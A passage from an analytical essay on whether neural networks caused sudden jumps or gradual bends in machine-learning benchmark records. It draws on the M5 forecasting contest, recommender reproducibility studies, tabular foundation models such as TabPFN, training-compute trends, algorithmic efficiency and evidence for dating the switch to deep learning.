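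In the next contest, M5, held in 2020, entrants had to forecast 28 days of sales for products in ten Walmart stores. Most of the leading entries used boosted trees, usually from a program called LightGBM.

| Place | Method | Error below the best benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boosted trees | 22.4 |
| 2 | Boosted trees, adjusted with a neural network's forecasts | 21.3 |
| 3 | Average of 43 neural networks | 20.2 |
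| 4 | Boosted trees | 20.1 |
| 5 | Boosted trees | 20.1 |

The best benchmark was a form of exponential smoothing, and only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat it. The winner was an undergraduate with little forecasting experience.

The winners of the two previous contests had beaten their benchmarks by less than 10%, but M5's larger gain can't be credited to better methods alone, because the data changed too. M4's series came from unrelated sources and had no dates attached, whereas M5's were all from one retailer, covered the same days and included prices, holidays and promotions. This gave programs that learn from many series at once much more information. The gain was also uneven, with the 50 best entries reducing the error by an average of 40% for Walmart's total sales but only about 3% for individual products. Even if M5 did mark a break in forecasting, the break came mainly from boosted trees,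 not from deep learning.

### Recommendation

A recommendation program predicts which products, films or articles a person will choose next. Neural methods came to dominate research on this task within a few years. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) checked whether accuracy had also improved. They found 18 relevant papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, tried to reproduce each one with the original code and data, and succeeded with seven.

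Carefully tuned simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar histories chose, often beat six of the seven neural methods on the same data. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

One of the six neural methods came from a 2018 paper that gave no information on how the older methods in its comparison were tuned. On a dataset of product reviews from the site Epinions, the neural method's top five recommendations included the item the researchers had hidden 42% of the time. Recommending the most popular items to everyone did so 54% of the time. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

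As in document search, weak baselines made progress look faster than it was. The 11 papers that the first study couldn't reproduce might include real advances, and companies may have had better systems than the published ones. Still, the published research gives no good evidence of a break in recommendation before 2019.

### Why networks had less to add

Learning features automatically helps less with tables than with photographs, because a column such as age or income is already a useful feature. Convolutional networks also rely on neighbouring pixels being related, whereas the order of a table's columns is usually arbitrary.

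Grinsztajn and his co-authors tested part of this explanation by replacing the columns with random mixtures of them. A new column might be 0.6 times age minus 0.8 times income, with both on a common scale. The mixtures contain the same information, but the individual columns are no longer meaningful. The networks beat the trees on this mixed data, so the trees' lead depended on having meaningful columns to test one at a time.

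Tables also contain many useless columns. Removing the least important half barely affected a boosted-tree program. Adding columns of random numbers hurt simple networks more than trees. In a third experiment, the researchers smoothed out irregular patterns in the training answers. This clearly lowered the trees' accuracy but made little difference to the networks, which suggests that the networks had already been missing those patterns.

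Another likely reason is a shortage of data, as with grammar and names. Hollmann and colleagues report that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a popular site for sharing tables, have fewer than 10,000 rows. Combining tables is difficult because the same number can be a price in one table and a temperature in another.

Time series have an order that a network can use, so a lack of structure can't explain the M4 results. Smyl blames short series and the absence of other information, such as prices. M5 supports this explanation. It provided more than five years of daily sales for 30,490 combinations of product and store, and an entry made only of neural networks came close to winning. But boosted trees, which also benefited from the extra data, still won.

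These reasons explain the recommendation results less well. A customer's ID number has no more meaning than a pixel, and large services have plenty of data. The reproducibility studies show that researchers had exaggerated the gains, but they don't explain why the real gains were so small.

### Networks trained on artificial tables

Hollmann and his co-authors got around the shortage of data by training their system, TabPFN, on artificial tables. They generated about 100 million of them, each with its own random rules linking the columns, hid some of the answers, and trained a Transformer to predict them. Given a real table, TabPFN uses the rows with known answers to predict the missing ones in one step, without further training.

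The developers tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. After tuning, it scored 0.952 on the classification tasks, compared with 0.822 for CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program. Without tuning, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the best older methods that had been tuned for four hours.

These scores exaggerate the gain in accuracy because they set the best method on each dataset to 1 and the worst to 0. If the worst method scored 0.90 on the original measure and the best scored 0.92, a lead of 0.13 on the new scale would be a gain of only 0.0026. TabPFN won on most datasets, but the rescaled scores don't show whether its lead was large enough to matter to a bank or a hospital.

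Later in 2025, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues published a broader comparison, *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets by hand, kept 51, and tested 16 methods on them. TabPFN and similar pretrained networks led on small tables. With enough tuning, the best networks trained separately on each table matched or beat boosted trees.

Differences between the tests may explain part of this change since 2022. Erickson and colleagues averaged the predictions of many differently tuned versions of each method, which the 2022 study hadn't done, and networks caught up only with this averaging. Only 12 of the 2022 study's datasets met their criteria, which exclude duplicates, faulty data and unsuitable tasks. The benchmark is also not fully independent, because two of its authors, Lennart Purucker and Frank Hutter, helped build TabPFN.

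Later versions of TabPFN extended the lead to larger tables. According to its developers' report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), the strongest version is more than 200 Elo points ahead of every method outside the TabPFN family on TabArena. The rating treats each dataset as a game between two methods, so a 200-point lead means winning on about three datasets in four, regardless of the margin.

In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) claimed that pretrained networks had replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard table benchmarks. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists Nick Erickson, the lead author of TabArena, and Léo Grinsztajn among *TabPFN-3.5*'s authors. Grinsztajn's authorship is a sign of how far opinion has moved since 2022, but researchers behind two of the main comparisons now also have a stake in the result.

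Results on data from particular fields are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 outperformed CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default, and on six of seven for predicting how much lenders lose. On medical records, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* was less favourable to the foundation models, as its title indicates.

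The change on tables looks more like a gradual takeover than a late jump. The 2025 version of TabPFN could handle tables 50 times as large as a preliminary version could, and by 2026 the lead had spread from small tables to larger ones. Accuracy on small tables may have jumped in 2025, but nobody can express that jump in years of progress without knowing how fast the best methods had been improving before.

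### Pretrained forecasting models and leaked test data

Developers have taken a similar approach to forecasting. Models such as Chronos and TimesFM learn from large collections of time series and can then forecast a new series without training on it. Their reported gains are harder to trust than TabPFN's, because the training collections may include the test data. TabPFN's developers avoided this problem by training on artificial tables.

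Leaks are hard to find in time series. *It's TIME* (2026) explains that a list of numbers has no obvious meaning, and that the same data often circulate under different names. A model can also learn about the test period indirectly. If its training data include one city's electricity use during a heatwave, it has an unfair advantage in forecasting a nearby city's use in the same week. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says the size of this indirect effect is largely unknown, and that researchers have shown only in isolated cases that training on the test data itself has a significant effect.

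One solution is to test models on data collected after their release, as the TIME benchmark does. *TSFMAudit* (2026) ran a leak-detection program on six pretrained models, using 50 TIME datasets for each, and flagged only eight of the 300 model-dataset pairs. This supports TIME as a clean test, but it doesn't show that the older benchmarks, on which developers reported many of their gains, are free of leaks.

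A late jump in forecasting is therefore possible but unproven. The M contests suggest a more gradual improvement. Entries based only on machine learning lost to a simple statistical benchmark in M4 in 2018, and an entry based only on neural networks came third in M5 in 2020. The comparison is rough, though, because M5 used Walmart sales data, which suited such methods much better than M4's short, unrelated series did.

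## Computing power, data and the switch to neural networks

Deep learning needs more computing power and data than most older methods, so growth in these inputs might explain when it took over. Computing power grew over decades, while a few records changed sharply within a year or two. Steady growth can still produce such a sudden change if researchers switch to a method some time after it has become better than the old one.

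### The bend in training compute

The main evidence on computing power is Sevilla and colleagues' finding that around 2010 the doubling time of training compute fell from about 21 months to about six. The plausible ranges, 17 to 29 months before 2010 and four to nine months after, don't overlap, so the change is well established.

Starting the fast period in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes its doubling time but greatly increases the apparent jump. With a 2010 start, the earlier fitted line ends at about 2 × 10^14 operations and the later one begins at about 10^15, five times higher. With a 2012 start, the earlier line ends at about 3 × 10^15 and the later one begins at about 10^17, more than 30 times higher. Most of that gap comes from placing the break too late, since in both versions the later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one in about 2009. A bend without a jump therefore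 fits the data well, but a small jump could easily go undetected because the data include only 19 systems from before 2010.

Before 2010, compute grew at roughly the rate of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chips didn't start improving several times as fast in 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since then to higher spending. Developers had little reason to spend more until they had methods that made good use of the extra compute. The faster growth is therefore partly a result of the switch to neural networks, as well as a possible cause of better records.

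Training compute may also have jumped in late 2015, when companies began to train some systems with 10 to 100 times the usual amount. Sevilla and colleagues start this group with AlphaGo and see a discontinuity around September 2015 among systems that set compute records. They picked out the large systems by eye and then chose a threshold that separated them, so the evidence for two distinct groups is weak. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaZero in 2017, compute doubled every 3.7 months if the large systems are included and every 4.5 months if they are left out.

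### Later fits and the AlphaGo problem

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. Its data started in 2010, so the new analysis could test for later breaks but not for the one around 2010. The table shows how much each alternative to steady exponential growth changed the BIC. A negative number means a better fit.

| Alternative to steady growth | All notable systems | Ten largest at each date, without two AlphaGo versions | Ten largest at each date, with them |
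|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | +6.2 | −20.9 | −37.9 |
| Jump | +9.5 | −19.2 | −44.2 |
| Hyperbolic growth | +2.7 | +39.1 | +36.7 |

Steady growth of 4.1 times a year best described notable systems as a whole. Among the largest systems, growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year around 2018, although the date could be anywhere from late 2016 to August 2019. A jump fits clearly better than a bend when the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two later versions of AlphaGo. Without these systems, a jump and a bend fit about equally well.

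Those two programs may not have been such extreme cases. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis in which GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. In a later list from Epoch AI, the ratio is nearly 500, mainly because the estimate for AlphaGo Zero is far lower. An apparent jump that depends on one or two estimates this uncertain deserves little confidence.

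Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has risen by only 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, so spending still accounts for most of the increase in compute.

### How a delay turns a bend into a jump

An invented example shows how steady growth in compute can produce a bend or a jump. Suppose the error rates of an old and a new method, in per cent, depend on compute C as follows:

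old error = 30 × C^(−0.05)

new error = 60 × C^(−0.15)

The new method starts with a higher error, but each doubling of compute lowers that error by 9.9%, compared with 3.4% for the old method.

| Compute, C | Old method, error (%) | New method, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| 1,024 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 4,096 | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| 32,768 | 17.8 | 12.6 |
| 131,072 | 16.6 | 10.2 |

The curves cross where C^0.1 = 2, which gives C = 2^10 = 1,024 and an error of 21.2%. If every researcher switches there, the record follows the old curve down to 21.2% and the new curve afterwards. It bends but doesn't jump, because both methods have the same error at that point.

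If researchers keep using the old method until compute reaches 32,768, the record drops from 17.8% to 12.6% in one step. After that, the record is the same as if they had switched on time. The delay turns a bend in the trend into a jump followed by faster progress, even though neither method improved suddenly.

The delay lasted five doublings of compute. At the old rate, a fall from 17.8% to 12.6% would take another ten doublings, so the jump equals twice as many years of progress as the delay lasted. If compute doubles every six months, a delay of two and a half years produces a jump of five years of progress.

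Unused computing capacity can make the jump larger. Suppose researchers had 32,768 units of compute available but ran the old method on only 1,024, perhaps because it couldn't use the faster chips. Switching to the new method and using all 32,768 units would cut the record from 21.2% to 12.6%.

A change in how fast compute grows would also bend the trend. With compute doubling every 21 months, the old method's error falls by 2% a year. Doubling every six months raises that to almost 7%, and also switching to the new method raises it to 19%. If both changes happened at about the same time, no one could tell from the records alone how much each contributed.

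### How late was the switch on ImageNet?

ImageNet results give a rough estimate of the delay. The record error fell by 9% in the year before AlexNet and by about 34% per year after it. If hand-designed systems and neural networks had improved at those respective rates before 2012, the networks' error would have fallen by about 28% per year relative to that of the older systems. AlexNet's 16.4% error was 31% below the 23.6% expected for 2012 from the earlier trend. Networks would therefore have matched the older systems just over a year earlier, at about the time of the 2011 contest.

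On these assumptions, a delay of one contest could have produced the whole apparent jump. The calculation can't show that a network would have won or tied in 2011, because there are no earlier network scores on ImageNet to measure the rate from. Other evidence is needed to show whether the ingredients were already available.

Researchers were using GPUs for machine learning before AlexNet. According to Sevilla and colleagues, researchers had described this use by 2005. In 2009 a team used GPUs to train a network with 100 million adjustable weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. Researchers had also run support vector machines on GPUs by 2008, so the chips were useful for more than neural networks.

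Nor did AlexNet use an exceptional amount of compute. The following estimates come from Epoch AI, rescaled so that AlexNet equals 1.

| System | Date | Training compute (AlexNet = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network for predicting words | September 2010 | 0.11 |
| IDSIA's networks for digits | September 2011 | 0.11 |
| Network trained on unlabelled images | July 2012 | 1.3 |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 1 |
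| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-152 | December 2015 | 21 |

AlexNet used about nine times as much compute as the largest 2010 network on the list. At the usual rate after 2010, compute would have grown about 18-fold in those two years. AlexNet's compute was therefore not above the trend, so a sudden increase in compute can't explain its score.

The data arrived more abruptly than computing power, which improves a little with each new chip. ImageNet's first contest, in 2010, came with 1.2 million labelled photographs. GPUs were usable well before then, but a network of AlexNet's size would have had too few labelled photographs to learn from until 2010, so only the delay after that could have mattered for this task.

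But more data didn't produce a jump by itself. Hand-designed systems had the same photographs in the first two contests, and they lowered the record error rate by only 9% from the first to the second. The new dataset made a large improvement possible, but no team entered a network that could achieve it for two years.

### Beliefs and missing techniques

Many researchers didn't try because they believed deep networks were too hard to train or that large ones would only memorise their training data. Leech and colleagues also describe the influence of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who once told a presenter that neural networks were "an idea with no future". He and Seymour Papert proved that shallow networks couldn't represent some complex tasks, and many researchers took this as a reason to avoid networks altogether.

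Small tests could have made these beliefs seem correct. In the invented example, a researcher with 256 units of compute would find that the new method makes more errors and reasonably choose the old one. The close results on the MNIST digits in 1999 fit this pattern, although they don't show that the curves for real methods crossed.

Leech and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argues that the delay was mainly due to hardware. Training deep networks was impractical because ordinary processors couldn't do enough multiplications in parallel and lost time moving data to and from memory. Chipmakers then spent billions of dollars developing GPUs for graphics, and these happened to suit neural networks. Hooker calls this winning a "hardware lottery". Her argument explains the slow progress of the 1980s and 1990s well, but it is weaker for the years just before 2012, when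 the chips were already available.

Some of the delay also came from gaps in knowledge. AlexNet used dropout, which was new in 2012, and later networks needed further inventions. Leech and colleagues cite an analysis that found that getting from the best practices of 2011 to a 95% accurate ImageNet model required at least batch normalisation, which keeps the values passed between layers in a stable range, and skip connections and residual blocks, which let information bypass some layers. A researcher with plenty of GPUs in 2011 could therefore have trained something like AlexNet, but probably not the systems that won the ImageNet competition a few years later.

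GoogLeNet's results support this. It used about three times as much compute as AlexNet, yet the record error in 2014 was less than half of AlexNet's. The comparison is rough because the compute estimates may not cover every network that the teams averaged for their contest entries. Still, better designs must have contributed to the fall in error.

### Speech, Go and proteins

In speech recognition, researchers switched to neural networks early. The first deep network for telephone calls scored about the same as a strong older system in 2011, so researchers adopted the method close to the point where the two were equal. The record error rate then fell faster but without an initial jump, as we would expect from the example when the switch happens at that point.

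Training compute for Go rose suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that the October 2015 version of AlphaGo used about 5,500 times as much compute as any earlier game-playing system on its list, but only about a quarter more than the largest language system from December 2014. The computing capacity already existed, and DeepMind was the first to apply so much of it to Go. A smooth trend across the field can therefore hide a jump in the compute that researchers use for a single task.

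Compute is a less convincing explanation for the protein results. AlphaFold 2 used about 30 times as much training compute as AlphaFold, which competed two years earlier, but the general growth in training compute would have produced about an 18-fold increase over that time. The extra compute probably helped, but the jump in accuracy seems to come more from AlphaFold 2's new design.

### Getting more from the same compute

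Better methods can also reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained image networks from different years until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per photograph by the number of photographs each network processed. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made computation about 11 times cheaper.

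Much of the gain came from needing fewer passes through the training photographs. The 2019 network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes, and each took half as much arithmetic. The earlier GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes, but each took more than twice as much arithmetic, so the total arithmetic fell only 4.3-fold.

The exact figures depend on how the researchers trained the networks. AlexNet nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its inventors had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. For the newer networks, Hernandez and Brown also replaced sudden changes in the size of the training steps with gradual ones, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

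*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a faster estimate for image classification, in which compute requirements halved every nine months. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 650-fold over seven years, roughly 15 times the gain Hernandez and Brown measured. Both estimates show rapid improvement, but they differ too much to establish how far the later records were due to efficiency rather than greater compute.

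Researchers can also hold compute constant and compare accuracy. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) does this using the number of arithmetic operations a network needs to classify one photograph. AlexNet needed 1.42 billion and ranked the right category first 56.5% of the time. EfficientNet-B1, a 2019 network trained without extra data, needed 1.40 billion and was right 79.1% of the time. Accuracy would therefore have kept improving even if researchers had never built networks that needed more computation to run.

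None of these comparisons can show whether efficiency jumped in 2012, because they all start with AlexNet. They do help explain the steady progress after 2012, since gains from more compute and from better use of it combined. Fast gains in efficiency also weren't unique to neural networks. Hernandez and Brown cite a test of software for scheduling and similar optimisation problems, in which speed doubled about every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. The head of a company that sells such software designed the test, so he had a reason to show large gains.

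### Gains that appear only at scale

A single efficiency figure assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption on language models. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network before 2017, in a range of sizes on the same web text. They then measured each model's loss, a score that is lower when it predicts the next piece of text better, and fitted this equation to the best results at each level of compute:

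loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with early design choices | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

These curves have the same form as the invented example. The modern Transformer has a higher starting value than the LSTM but a steeper slope, so its advantage grows with compute. The fitted curves cross at roughly 10^13 operations. This crossing is an extrapolation, because the researchers fitted only results above 10^16, and the Transformer was ahead throughout the range they tested.

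The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The estimated saving at the scale of 2017 models is about 77-fold. Despite this advantage, the Transformer beat the previous English–German translation record by only two BLEU points, while using a fraction of the training compute. Part of its advantage went into reducing training compute, which a history of record scores doesn't measure.

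Most of the smaller improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested each saved less than half of the compute, and their savings overlapped. The separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but the actual combined gain at small scale was 7.9-fold. Multiplying published improvements can therefore exaggerate progress even when each measurement is correct.

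They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012 at the compute levels of 2023, compared with perhaps 20-fold at 10^16 operations. On a log scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text together account for 88% of the larger figure. An earlier study led by Anson Ho estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same years, or a doubling about every eight months.

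One discovery can produce growing savings for years as developers increase compute, so a smooth rise in measured efficiency doesn't mean that researchers made a steady stream of discoveries. The measured rate also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold.

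The estimates for large models are uncertain because they extrapolate from small networks by several orders of magnitude. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning at each size. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations the same, gives a total gain of anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The experiments are much better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale than of its size by 2023.

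## One break or several, and in which years

Records broke from their earlier trends in different years depending on the task, and in some tasks they stayed on trend throughout the 2010s. The table compares the evidence on photographs, faces, speech, text, games, proteins and tabular data. Text and games have two rows each because results within each differed so much. Cells are empty where there is no reliable value.

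| Task | Earlier results | Same test throughout? | Years early | Kind of break | First strong neural result | First neural record | Neural methods the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 2010–2011 | Categories changed | 3–5 | Bend, perhaps also a jump | 2010, on digits | 2012 | 2013 |
| Recognising faces | 1993–2013 | Photographs and task changed | Under 1 to 50 | Unclear | 2014, on an easier test | By 2018 | By 2018 |
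| Transcribing telephone calls | 1995–2004 | Calls changed | 0–1 | Bend | 2009, on read sentences | 2011–2014 | After 2012 |
| Translation | | Yes | | Bend | 2014 | 2015 | By 2018 |
| Grammar and names | 2003–2017 | Yes, but training text grew | 5–6 (names) | Jump | 2014 | By 2017 | |
| Go | 2006–2015 | Hardware differed | 2–6 | Jump and bend | 2015 | 2015 | |
| Chess | 1984–2017 | Hardware changed in 2008 | 1–2 | Neither | 2017 | 2017 | |
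| Hardest protein structures | 2006–2016 | New proteins each round | Under 1 to 52 | Bend, then a jump | 2018 | 2018 | |
| Tables | | No long series | | None in the 2010s | 2025 | 2025 | |

"Years early" measures the size of the step when neural networks took over. The ranges come from using different scales or different earlier trends. The speech and chess figures compare one method with another, so elapsed time is not subtracted from them.

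Lasting increases in the rate of progress are more common than one-off jumps. In image recognition, speech recognition, translation, Go and protein structure prediction, records kept improving quickly for at least two years after neural networks took the lead. After a one-off jump, progress would have returned to its earlier pace.

The largest estimated jumps come from the benchmarks with the weakest earlier trends. The jump for faces equals 50 years of earlier progress only when compared with a few slow years, and the jump for proteins equals 52 years only if scores had hardly been rising before. Chess has the longest and most regular earlier record, and neural networks added only one or two years of progress there. A long record makes it harder to mistake a slow spell for the normal rate, though the gain in chess may also have been small because the hand-written formulas that networks replaced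 were unusually good.

The dates differ too much for a single break. Depending on the benchmark, neural networks set their first record anywhere from 2011 or 2012 to 2018, or in 2025 for tabular data. Progress on some benchmarks also sped up without deep networks. Better statistical methods produced most of the 2016 gain in predicting protein contacts, and progress in face verification may have accelerated around 2000.

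Methods spread from field to field, so these breaks were not independent. Ott and colleagues note that researchers took convolutional networks from images to text classification, and later Transformers from text to images. ResNet, designed for photographs, helped with transcribing telephone calls and predicting protein structures. The seven cases therefore look more like one change of method that reached different tasks at different times than like seven separate tests of whether performance can jump.

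Computing power doesn't obviously explain the order of the breaks. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that between 2009 and 2022 training compute doubled about every 6.0 months for vision systems and every 4.8 months for language systems. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but compute for language grew, if anything, faster, even though the breaks in the records for translation and grammar came later than those for photographs.

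### What each date measures

The first strong neural result gave researchers evidence that the method could compete, but the benchmark curve itself changed with the first neural record. A regression on record scores comes closest to dating that record. The year neural methods became the norm depends on how quickly other researchers switched, which can happen well after the first record, or before it if researchers become enthusiastic before the results justify it.

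Deep networks recognized read sentences well in 2009 and matched a strong older system on telephone calls in 2011, but most speech recognition programs still used the older design in 2012. A historian could reasonably date the break in speech to any of these years, depending on the question.

ImageNet contestants switched much faster, within a year of AlexNet's strong result in 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and that 24 teams entered that year, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. At least ten of the 2013 teams beat the best hand-designed system of 2012 at naming objects, and at least four of them also beat AlexNet.

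Even within the ImageNet contest, the date of the break depends on the task. The winner of the 2013 detection task still found objects with hand-designed measurements of colour and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores afterwards. By 2014, almost every team in the contest used convolutional networks.

### The case for 2010

Sevilla and colleagues think 2010 fits the evidence better than the usual starting date of 2012. They give earlier examples of three features that people associate with AlexNet: large size, the use of GPUs and a clear lead over traditional methods.

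Models at least as large as AlexNet had existed since the early 2000s, and networks about as deep since 2010. Earlier networks had also been trained on GPUs, IDSIA had set records on handwritten digits, and Mikolov's recurrent network had succeeded on newspaper text.

Sevilla and colleagues also cite speech recognition, where they conclude that researchers turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet competed. In 2009 Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton organised a workshop on deep learning for speech recognition and suggested that the field would need deep architectures to overcome its remaining problems. By 2012 the four leading laboratories had published a joint review in favour of the approach.

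Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. One of the three large early models cited, Viola and Jones's 2001 object detector, wasn't a neural network; it used boosting to combine simple image features. The speech evidence mainly shows what leading researchers expected, since their own review described the older design as still the usual one. The evidence from digits and newspaper text is stronger, because neural networks had produced leading results on both by 2010.

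These strong early results show that deep networks could compete by 2010, but not that records across machine learning began to improve faster that year.

The compute data can't settle the dispute, because moving the start of the new period from 2010 to 2012 reclassifies only seven systems and barely changes the doubling times. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 for the historical reasons above, not by searching for the date that best fitted the data. In a separate analysis of systems that set records for compute, they start the faster period in 2009, but that period includes only seven systems, and its doubling time could be anywhere from three to twelve months.

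The main ingredients were available around 2010, and the ImageNet record came in 2012. The first neural records in translation, Go and protein structure prediction came later, between 2015 and 2018.

### The order in which fields switched

The benchmark results conflict with the order that Leech and colleagues give, which puts computer vision first, machine translation fourth and speech last. Neural networks were competitive at recognizing speech in telephone calls in 2011, a year before AlexNet, but did not set a record in translation until 2015.

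The likely explanation is that Leech and colleagues use a stricter definition of dominance. For speech, they cite work that they also cite elsewhere in support of end-to-end training, in which one network handles a whole task from nearly raw input to final answer. The 2011 speech network replaced only one part of the older design, whereas the 2014 translation networks handled the whole task. Speech could therefore have been the last to adopt complete neural systems even though it was among the first to benefit from neural networks.

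For a history of performance, the earlier date matters more, because error rates began to fall faster after that first, partial switch.

The order also depends on the kind of network. Leech and colleagues describe large Transformers as spreading from machine translation to language modelling, then to computer vision and speech, and then to systems that combine several kinds of data. Vision was the first field to adopt deep learning but the third to adopt Transformers. Each design spread from the field where it first succeeded, so the order seems to reflect where the design originated as well as how well it suited the data.

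### Dating the switch by counting papers

Another way to date the switch is to measure how much research used deep learning. *Deep learning, deep change* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) examined about 134,000 papers on computer science and machine learning from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. An algorithm grouped words that tended to appear together in the papers' summaries into 28 topics. The researchers counted a paper as deep learning if it scored highly enough on either of two topics containing terms such as "deep learning" and "convolutional neural networks".

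By this measure, deep learning's share of papers rose fivefold, from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards. The result was similar for each year's most highly cited papers, so growth in minor work doesn't explain it. Nesta, the London organisation where the three researchers worked, elsewhere gives a fourfold rise since 2012. Leech and colleagues cite a thirtyfold increase in the rate of neural network publications between 2010 and 2020, but that counts papers, not their share of all research, so it also reflects the general growth of research.

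Klinger and colleagues chose 2012 as the break date, rather than estimating it, because a landmark paper on deep learning in computer vision, evidently AlexNet's, came out that year. They then averaged deep learning's share of papers on each side of that date. A later break could give the same averages. For example, if researchers published the same number of papers each year from 2012 to 2017, and deep learning's share stayed at 3% through 2014 and then jumped to 27%, the six-year average would still be 15%.

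The publication dates suggest that much of the growth did come later. The average publication year was about 2015.9 for deep learning papers and 2013.6 for the others. Klinger and colleagues dated papers by their formal publication rather than their first appearance online. Journals and conferences take time to publish, so researchers may have switched to deep learning somewhat earlier than these averages indicate.

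The share also depends on the definition. The main count includes about 15,000 deep learning papers, but a stricter one includes only 1,604. Topics were identified partly by the term "neural network", so some of the 3% before 2012 may be work on older, shallow networks. If so, deep learning actually grew more than fivefold.

Even a perfect count would date researchers' interest, which ran ahead of performance in recommendation and behind it in speech.

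### What large collections of benchmarks add

Seven tasks are a small sample, and people remember some of them because a record fell dramatically. Studies of hundreds of benchmarks reduce both problems. Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 image and text benchmarks covering 947 tasks. They describe the gains as prone to "unforeseen bursts" and find few regular patterns in how individual tasks improved.

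Measuring gains as shares of each benchmark's total gain probably makes some of these bursts look larger. Only about half of the benchmarks have results from three or more dates. A benchmark with exactly three record results has two gains, so at least one of them must be half of the total or more, even if nothing unusual happened.

Missing records can also make steady progress look like a burst. If the best error rate falls from 30% to 27%, 24% and 21%, but the collection leaves out the two middle results, three small gains look like one large one. Ott and colleagues estimate that their source includes about a third of the papers that set records. They based this on a sample of 365 papers, only 14 of which contained a new record, so the true share could be between about a fifth and just over half. Some bursts were surely real, but the collection can't show how common they were.

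Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, took a more formal approach. Their dataset contains 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks. They fitted a model to the 254 benchmarks with at least four records, using the logarithm of the ratio of errors to correct answers, the scale that corrects for S-shaped scores:

log(L_t − L_(t+1)) = α + β·log(t) + random variation

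L_t is the value of the t-th record on that scale, so the left side is the log of the size of the next gain. α sets the size of the first gain and β determines how quickly later gains shrink. On average, α was −1.55 and β was −0.57.

With those values, a typical first gain would lower an error rate of 30% to 25.7%, while a typical tenth gain would lower it only to 28.8%. Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by hiding the last gain on each benchmark and predicting it from the earlier ones. The model's average prediction error was 37% smaller than that of a forecast that the record wouldn't improve.

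However, the random variation is large. They estimate that roughly one gain in fifty is about ten times as big as recent ones, and they conclude that sudden large improvements are unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

AlexNet's gain isn't especially rare under this model, which puts the probability of a gain at least that large at about 12%. AlexNet was the second improvement on the ImageNet record, and its gain measured 0.57 on the model's scale, compared with 0.14 for a typical second gain. But the gain is ordinary only by the standards of the benchmarks in the dataset, which come largely from the period of fast progress.

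The model also can't detect a bend, because t counts records rather than years. Ten improvements in one year look the same as ten improvements in ten years, so the number of records a year could double without changing the model.

It also doesn't include sudden changes in trend. Erdil and Sevilla first developed the method on speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. They saw some clear breaks among 25 series with at least 50 records each, but too few to model. No benchmark in the machine learning data has more than 14 record results.

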